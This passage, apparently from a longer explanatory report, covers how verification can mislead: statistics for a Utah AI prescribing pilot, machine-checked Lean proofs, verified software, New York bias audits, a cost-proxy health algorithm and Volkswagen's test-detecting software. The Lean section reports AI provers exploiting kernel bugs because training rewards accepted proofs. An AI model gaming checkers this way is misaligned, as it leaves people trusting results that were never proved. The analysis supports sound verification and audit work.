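These limits apply to the error rate averaged over all patients. If 20 of the 500 have another skin condition that resembles acne, and no errors are found among those 20, the error rate for such patients could still be nearly 14 per cent. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, is better designed in this respect. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so finding no errors would put an upper limit of 1.2 per cent on the error rate for each class.

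Nolla's system can move to the next stage despite some disagreements with physicians. The targets include 95 per cent agreement, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. If the system disagrees with physicians in five of 100 cases, its long-run disagreement rate could be as high as 10 per cent. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 8 per cent would meet the agreement target in about 18 per cent of 100-case attempts.

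Physicians disagree with each other, so a disagreement with the AI is not necessarily an error. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, state officials reported early in the Doctronic pilot that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. A 95 per cent target is hard to interpret without such a comparison.

Agreement can also conceal errors. Nolla's physicians approve a prescription that the AI has already written, which is easier to accept than to rethink. If they notice only 80 per cent of errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.7 per cent even when they find none in 100 cases. Their independence is also limited, because the company's chief medical advisor belongs to the team that oversees the pilot. The state could ask outside physicians to choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, and then compare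 the two.

If a software update introduces a fault in the third stage, each affected patient has a one in ten chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all of the first k affected patients is 0.9ᵏ. This falls below 5 per cent once 29 patients are affected, however many prescriptions the company issues. The review of side effects should catch harmful faults sooner. A treatment that merely fails to work may go unnoticed for longer, unless patients report it in their weekly check-ins or write to a physician through the app.

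The pilot therefore depends partly on patients who complain, and its terms protect their right to do so. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It also allows the company to give case data, without names or other identifying details, to outside auditors approved by the state.

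## What machine-checked proofs guarantee and how they can mislead

Physicians who review 100 AI-written prescriptions and find no errors still can't rule out an error rate of 3 per cent. A mathematical proof can rule out errors completely, because it covers every case at once, but someone has to check that the proof is correct. Journal referees traditionally do this by reading it, and they sometimes miss mistakes. Checking with a proof assistant is the strictest standard of reproducibility in regular use. The software checks every step mechanically, so anyone who runs it on the same file should get the same verdict.

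### From a claim to a verdict

Take the claim that adding two even numbers always gives an even number. To check it in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, someone first has to translate it into a formal statement, such as:

for all whole numbers a and b, there is a whole number c with 2a + 2b = 2c

They then write a proof, which here only has to give c = a + b and cite the rule that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean passes the proof to its *kernel*, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules and accepts the proof only if every step follows from them. If the author had chosen c = a, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

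The proof checker's verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. Even if an AI model tries thousands of bad ideas before one works, readers don't have to trust the model or its account of its reasoning.

Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof must still trust some parts of the checking system, called the *trusted base*, to be correct. In Lean, these include the kernel, the computer that runs it, and the axioms, which are assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. The formal statement must also mean the same as the original claim. The kernel cannot check this, because it only receives the formal version.

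### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long. A referee who spent ten seconds on each line and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 23 years to read it.

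The previous week, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, had set out four questions to ask about any such proof. A day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof met all four criteria. Their joint statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explains how:

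| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the Riemann hypothesis? | Used the definition in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools |
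| Is the proof valid? | Ran the exported proof through Lean's kernel and several others, written in different programming languages |

Exporting turns a proof into a long list of definitions and logical steps, with no code that could run. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes many of these checks. The export was 62 gigabytes. An independent kernel, nanoda, accepted it in 28 minutes using 80 parallel threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes using 64. A third kernel, lean4lean, checked the 175,187 compiled files one by one. Five exceeded its default step limit, and it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

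Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool made by Anthropic, the company that produced the proof. Readers can check the result themselves, because the page gives SHA-256 hashes of the files and instructions for repeating the check. The fastest method needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. A 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was harder to check. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at it, but the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide access to a bigger one.

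People still have to read the statement. In ordinary language, the statement is that every complex number s where zeta equals zero has real part ½, unless s is a negative even number or s = 1. The release also includes proofs of versions for related functions, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines of code that a person has to understand to know what all the theorems mean.

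Even one clause in a formal statement can need careful thought. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Loeffler and Stoll's definition in Mathlib (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025) gives it an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. According to Artificial Wasteland, Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude s = 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. Excluding it makes no difference, because the arbitrary value isn't 0. If the value had been 0, the statement without the exclusion would have been false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis.

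On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Sutherland checked this one too, but it uses a newer version of Mathlib. The statement is worded the same in both, but some of the definitions it relies on have changed, and Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked that the two are equivalent. They are unlikely to differ in a way that matters, because this part of Mathlib is closely watched. But anyone who wants to replay a proof exactly has to record the library version, just as an insurer has to record the version of its model.

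### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The Xena post gives a Lean version that looks right but leaves out the word "positive". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. People usually notice this kind of missing condition because nobody can prove the result, so a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

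Contradictory assumptions are an extreme case. Suppose a theorem begins "let n be a whole number above 5 and below 3". Any conclusion about n then counts as proved, because no such n exists that could be a counterexample. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a real example from a set of combinatorics problems. The problem assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than N, but its Lean version made every shorter length count as a period. No sequence could meet the assumption, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

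Subtraction can cause trouble too, because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives. Subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this to write a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Roughly, the trick is to express the requirement that primes p and q add up to n as (p + q) − n = 0. When subtraction stops at zero, this only requires p + q to be no larger than n, so the pair 3 and 3 passes for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the statement as written is true. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, only one equals 3 + 3.

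Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. They examined about 10,000 problems across 13 variants of these collections, counting revised copies and subsets separately. Their software issued 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero (which Lean defines as 0) and 796 about subtraction that might stop at zero. A warning means only that the software could not rule out a mistake.

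For 398 of the findings, the software also produced a machine-checkable certificate of the defect. Half of these came from one collection, ProverBench, whose files declared axioms, which a prover can cite without proving. In 79 cases the software found specific numbers that made the statement false. The same faulty problem can appear in several variants, so 398 out of 10,000 is not an error rate.

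These defects can raise or lower a prover's score. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 impossible problems, one AI prover went from solving none of them to solving three, and another went from none to two. In a different collection, correcting statements that had been too easy lowered the scores. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the problems are sound.

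The researchers also had language models compare the formal statements with the original problems. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the known errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct. Experts can use a model like this to decide where to look, but they still have to judge which warnings are correct.

Some theorems require reading far more than twenty lines. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. According to the Xena post, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The post argues that the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. A random slip in a definition would probably make such a precise theorem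 false, and therefore impossible to prove. But a slip that made the theorem weaker could still go unnoticed.

A reader can also be misled about which result was checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so any false assurance would come from readers assuming that the Lean code proved the main result.

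Even when the formal statement is right, the machine checks only the formal proof, not the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. An AI that translates a flawed argument into Lean may repair or replace the flawed step to get the proof accepted. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, but someone who wants to reuse a method from the paper still has to check the written argument, which may differ from the Lean proof just as a judge's stated reasons may differ from the real ones.

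### Proofs that exploit the checker

Bugs in a kernel used to matter less, because a mathematician making an honest mistake was unlikely to trigger one. An AI system may search for bugs deliberately, or it may exploit one because its training rewards accepted proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in older versions of Lean. A single bug can be enough to prove anything, because if a kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, such as a number being both above 5 and below 3, every other statement follows from it.

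In 2026 people began using AI to look for such bugs, and with Claude's help they found seven in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one in Lean's kernel in July, and the developers fixed it on the 22nd. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and such a program already had cruder ways to interfere. Anyone who exported the proof and checked it separately was safe.

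Separate checking did not catch the next bug. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The false disproof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains how this happened. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition, so a proof could hide an invalid expression there. Nanoda did check that part, but the older version had an unrelated bug that made it miss a wrong name elsewhere, and it accepted the expression that Lean's kernel skipped in the Collatz file. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of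 a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

Two independent checkers give much better protection against accidents than against an attacker. If each misses one accidentally bad proof in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about one in a million. Someone who knows a bug in each can write a bad proof that passes both every time. Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda bug report, which was already public. Lean4lean would not have helped either, because its author had copied the flawed part of the design from Lean's kernel.

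OpenAI's Daniel Selsam used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more bugs in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists the fixes and notes that one of these bugs could also get past separate checking unless the user ran another kernel. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more bugs, which developers had found by using AI to attack the kernel.

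A bug outside the kernel can also produce a misleading result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, meaningless proof with the blue tick marks that Lean displays for accepted theorems. The security company had found a flaw in a function that extracts parts of a text. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Successful compilation alone would therefore have been weak evidence, and the checks on the exported proof mattered more.

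### How Lean's developers responded

One defence is to restrict what a proof may rely on. A tool called comparator checks that the proof establishes the intended statement, allows only a conservative set of axioms, and forbids some shortcuts. One forbidden shortcut lets a proof rely on the output of a compiled program. This can save a lot of time, but it requires trusting the whole compiler, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of contradictions.

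Lean's developers have also made separate checking easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, released in October, that exports a proof and rechecks it in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the computer. A stricter mode runs four additional kernels.

Anyone can write a new kernel and enter it in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public contest that tests each one on valid and invalid proofs. In a round under way in late November 2026, nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs. The other 27 accepted none, although some declined to judge a few. Several entries are variants of one another, so the 36 are not all independent. The organisers publish most of the tests, so developers can fix their kernels to pass them, and a perfect score shows little about undiscovered bugs.

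Con-leche, one of the four additional kernels, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but not bugs in the compiler that turns it into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug that affects one is very unlikely to affect the other.

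Some trust is still necessary. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let an invalid proof through. The proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Old proofs also need maintenance. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a check of the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two of the files no longer compiled with the latest version of Lean. Thirteen sentences on the pages claimed more than the files proved, which no kernel could have detected.

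### Verified software

A machine-checked proof can show that a program has a certain property for every possible input, including those that a million tests would miss. The proof covers only the property in its specification, and it assumes that everything the program depends on works properly.

An AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from the programming language C to Lean. According to Lean's website, the new version passed the library's tests and the AI proved it correct. The central theorem, in simplified form, is:

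decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem holds for all data, at every compression level, as long as the data fits within the user's output limit. This guarantee is useful because a compression program that corrupts files is worse than none. But a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, and so would one whose files no other software could open. Only the tests check for those failures.

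The theorem also applies only to files that the library compressed itself, but attackers can send other files. A later investigation of the verified library found two bugs. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, in which a hostile file stops the program from working. Nobody had written a specification for that part of the code, so no proof covered it. The other was a heap overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. That bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, which the proof had assumed was correct.

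The investigation found no error in the proved code, which is good evidence for the method. But people run the whole program, including the unproved parts, so both bugs could affect them. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, which is separate from the kernel that checks proofs, so it did not cast doubt on the mathematical proofs Lean has checked.

A 2026 dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, also concerned what developers should be allowed to call "verified". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi reported flaws in Cryspen's software and argued that its reputation as formally verified gave users false assurance. Some of the flaws were in code that the proofs did not cover. Those flaws did not refute the proofs, but a user who installs a "verified library" may reasonably expect all of it to be verified. A list of the verified functions, the properties proved and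 the assumptions would be more useful than the label.

Such a list becomes more necessary as AI makes proofs easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that, in a project with its partner Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

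A proof about one library for RISC-V computer chips shows how specific these guarantees are. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No amount of ordinary testing could cover all those inputs. The proof does not show that the programs give the right answers, and it does not cover larger inputs or a customer's own program that uses the library differently or runs several threads at once.

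## Bias audits and other checks that measure the wrong thing

The proof about the RISC-V library covers little, but its limits are clear from its specification. Companies, by contrast, often claim far more for checks on hiring software than the results justify. Even if an auditor does every calculation correctly, readers can draw the wrong conclusion, because the published figure is only a proxy for what they care about. The same problem arises in a formal proof when the statement proved doesn't correctly express the intended theorem.

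The best-documented example is New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to have an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, for any automated tool it covers. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, adds that employers must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

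### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool puts forward, and the law's main statistic follows from it:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 700 people apply for a job and the tool selects 200 of them:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
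|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 80 | 26.7% | 0.89 |

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The law requires these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

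US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or any other pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others. Readers still tend to treat 0.8 as the pass mark, which the invented tool meets.

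### How a bad tool gets a good ratio

Now suppose that 30 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women can do the job, 210 people in all. The tool favours CVs that repeat phrases from the advertisement, and only 12 of the men and 8 of the women it selects are qualified. Choosing 200 applicants at random would have produced about 60 qualified people instead of 20. The impact ratio is still 0.89, because the formula doesn't take into account whether anyone is qualified.

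The same tool could also be rejecting nearly all older applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 500 | 190 | 38% | 1.00 |
| 40 and over | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.13 |

These are the same 700 people, grouped differently. The law does not require a comparison by age, disability or pregnancy, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every auditor reported only the required categories. Auditors are also allowed to omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 199 people even if the tool rejected all of them. The omitted groups were often Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

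An audit based on the median score can also miss a gap, because it need not use the cut-off the employer sets. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 18 of them are men, the selection rates are 18 per cent for men and 2 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.11.

Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If one employer's version selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, and another's does the reverse, the pooled ratio is 1, although each employer has a ratio of 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues found that several companies using HireVue's hiring tools, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted reports with what seemed to be the same underlying results. Legitimate pooling could explain this, but an applicant to one of these companies often cannot tell how much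 of the data came from that company.

### What the published audits contain

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first large search for these audits. Soon after the law took effect, 155 students looked through the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 per cent).

The students could not tell whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a model's score and an interview equal weight could therefore conclude that it needs no audit,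 even if a competitor using the same software needs one. Outsiders can confirm compliance but cannot establish a violation, a situation that *Null Compliance* names in its title.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. They also cite an earlier collection of 13 reports in which 96 per cent of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. Both figures can be accurate because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios, so a vendor and a critic could each truthfully quote the one that supports their case. If 4 per cent of ratios are low and an audit contains 20 of them, the chance of at least one low ratio is 56 per cent (1 − 0.96²⁰), assuming that low ratios occur independently.

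Most audits lacked data about some applicants. In 83 per cent of them, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several they lacked this information for more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If a group has A known applicants, of whom the tool selected S, and another x applicants have not stated their group, then assigning all x to the group gives

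S / (A + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x) / (A + x)

Suppose another 100 applicants in the invented example did not state their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 80/400, or 20 per cent. If it selected them, the rate would be 180/400, or 45 per cent. With the men's rate held at 30 per cent, the ratio reported as 0.89 could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5. By the same method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent.

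The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so in a large sample about half of every group will score above the median and every ratio will be close to 1, even if the tool being audited is badly biased.

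Some companies drew sweeping conclusions from bias audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted applicant numbers. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

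### Who checks the checks

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, the fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could help someone bring one. An employer with a bad result may therefore find it cheaper to risk the fine than to publish. If employers withhold bad results, the published audits would make hiring tools look better than they are.

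In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Nobody has ruled on those problems, but two reviewers who differ this much on the same documents are not applying a reproducible procedure.

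The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stronger enforcement.

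The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so reviewing them could reveal faulty audits but not employers that had published nothing. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because it had looked only at employers who were at least trying to comply, and most test complaints had failed to reach it. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

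### What changed in 2026

The audit requirements appear to have stayed the same. The description that Cunningham and Witt (2026) gave in August, in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, would also have been accurate in 2023. But enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and that its early priorities include algorithmic decisions. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

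Other states have different requirements. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, regardless of whether they have published a statistic. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not bias audits. Cunningham and Witt add that Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, but a badly specified test could also help an employer defend a discriminatory tool.

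The federal standards behind the New York audits may soon disappear. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. In July, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*, the commission voted to publish a proposal to stop collecting employers' demographic reports. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from those reports, so the city might have to write its own definitions.

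### Cost as a stand-in for need

In New York, the problem is the statistic the auditor uses. A tool can also be built to predict the wrong thing, and testing how accurately it does so will only confirm that it works as designed.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a case of this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. Without using race, it predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more.

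Sicker patients cost more on average, but at one hospital studied, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Unequal access to care was one likely reason. Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses, and one will cost $10,000 and the other $8,200. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, although the difference in rank isn't justified by their illnesses.

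The algorithm predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and white patients, so an auditor who compared predicted bills with actual bills would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health instead. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Giving equally sick patients an equal chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

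The researchers removed much of the problem by training a model on the same patients to predict chronic illnesses instead of costs, which raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. Cost would have been a reasonable target for an insurer setting next year's budget, but it was the wrong one for hospitals deciding who needed help.

### Describing a dog and applying a rule

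Developers can also choose the wrong target when they collect human judgements as training data. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked people about material such as photographs of dogs. One group answered factual questions, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, without knowing that a rule was involved. Another group read a rule, such as a landlord's ban on aggressive dogs, and decided whether each photograph showed a violation.

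The researchers then turned the factual answers into verdicts, so that a dog described as aggressive counted as breaking the ban. This produced more violations than asking people to apply the rule. The average gap ranged from about 8 percentage points for a dress code to about 20 for the dog ban. People seem to be more lenient when they know they are judging a violation than when they are only describing a picture.

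A model trained on factual descriptions wrongly predicted violations more often than one trained on people's decisions about whether a rule was violated, and it did worst on cases that people disagreed about. Descriptions are cheaper to collect and reuse than decisions, and a developer who also tests the model against descriptions could easily miss the problem because the model may score well.

People who apply the rule can be wrong, since they may excuse violations for bad reasons. But a landlord who replaces a building manager with the model will probably expect it to make the same decisions as the manager. If the model were trained on descriptive data, more tenants would be told to give up their dogs, even though nobody had decided to make the rule stricter.

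### The case for a narrow audit

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it produced evidence where there had been almost none. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise 116 audits only because employers had to publish them, and the Comptroller could find 17 potential problems only because there were documents to reread. The low ratios could also give a rejected applicant's lawyer a starting point. In 41 per cent of the sets of results that contained a low ratio, the tool had selected a group of non-white applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants.

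As *Null Compliance* points out, no law makes employers disclose bias among the people who review applications, so an applicant who avoids an audited tool cannot compare it with human review. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers gave up the tools because of the city's audit law, even though the city was not enforcing it. Whether that helped applicants depends on how those employers' recruiters decide, and nobody publishes figures on that.

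This defence works only if the records survive. Some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues had to archive copies themselves. They found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend a central public register that keeps old audits and lists a version number for each tool. A narrow audit also does less harm under an accurate name, such as "selection rates by race and sex". Readers of a "bias audit" may assume that the auditor looked for every kind of bias.

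### Testing the specification

An auditor can test the audit itself by running it on tools that are known to be bad. If a bad tool passes, the specification is missing something. The invented tools from this section would give these results:

| Deliberately bad tool | Impact ratio by sex | Extra check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every applicant a random score | About 1 | Are selected people better qualified than rejected ones? |
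| Rewards phrases copied from the advertisement | 0.89 | The same |
| Rejects nearly everyone aged 40 or over | 0.89 | Impact ratio by age |
| Puts mostly men among the very top scorers | 1 at the median | Impact ratio at the employer's real cut-off |

Testing an audit on deliberately bad tools takes little time and needs no data about real applicants. But it can only reveal gaps that somebody has thought of, since the auditor has to invent the tools.

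Outcome data can reveal problems that nobody expected. The employer follows up the people the tool selected and compares them with a small random sample of those it rejected. In the example, 20 of the 200 selected applicants were qualified, or 10 per cent. Of the 500 rejected applicants, 190 were qualified, or 38 per cent, so a random sample of 50 would contain about 19. Without that sample, the employer would know only that few of its recruits were qualified and might blame the labour market.

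The outcome used in an audit has to come from a different source than the tool's target. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they looked at diagnoses and test results as well as bills. Diagnoses are imperfect, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. Blood pressure readings and blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients who have been tested. When several measures with different weaknesses agree, the result is much harder to explain away.

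People affected by the decisions may notice an omission that the experts accepted. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the law's definition of a tool and its neglect of characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy. Older and disabled applicants would have had good reason to object to those omissions. However, people can object only to what they can see. A patient whom the cost algorithm passed over could not have known that someone equally ill, but with larger bills, had ranked higher. An auditor could show patients and doctors pairs of anonymised cases that the algorithm ranked differently and ask them who should have come first.

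## Audits manipulated by the organisation being audited

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised official emissions tests. Regulators had published the exact driving pattern that cars follow on the laboratory's rollers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the software detected this pattern and switched the car to a mode that met the limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The software's inputs included the position of the steering wheel and the air pressure, according to a list quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

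The laboratory test was repeatable and reproducible. Any laboratory that followed the procedure would have got a pass, because the procedure switched on the full emissions controls.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that two of the cars met the emissions limit in the laboratory, but on the road one exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies those two as Volkswagens. The third car mostly met the limit on the road, so faulty equipment was unlikely to explain the high readings from the other two.

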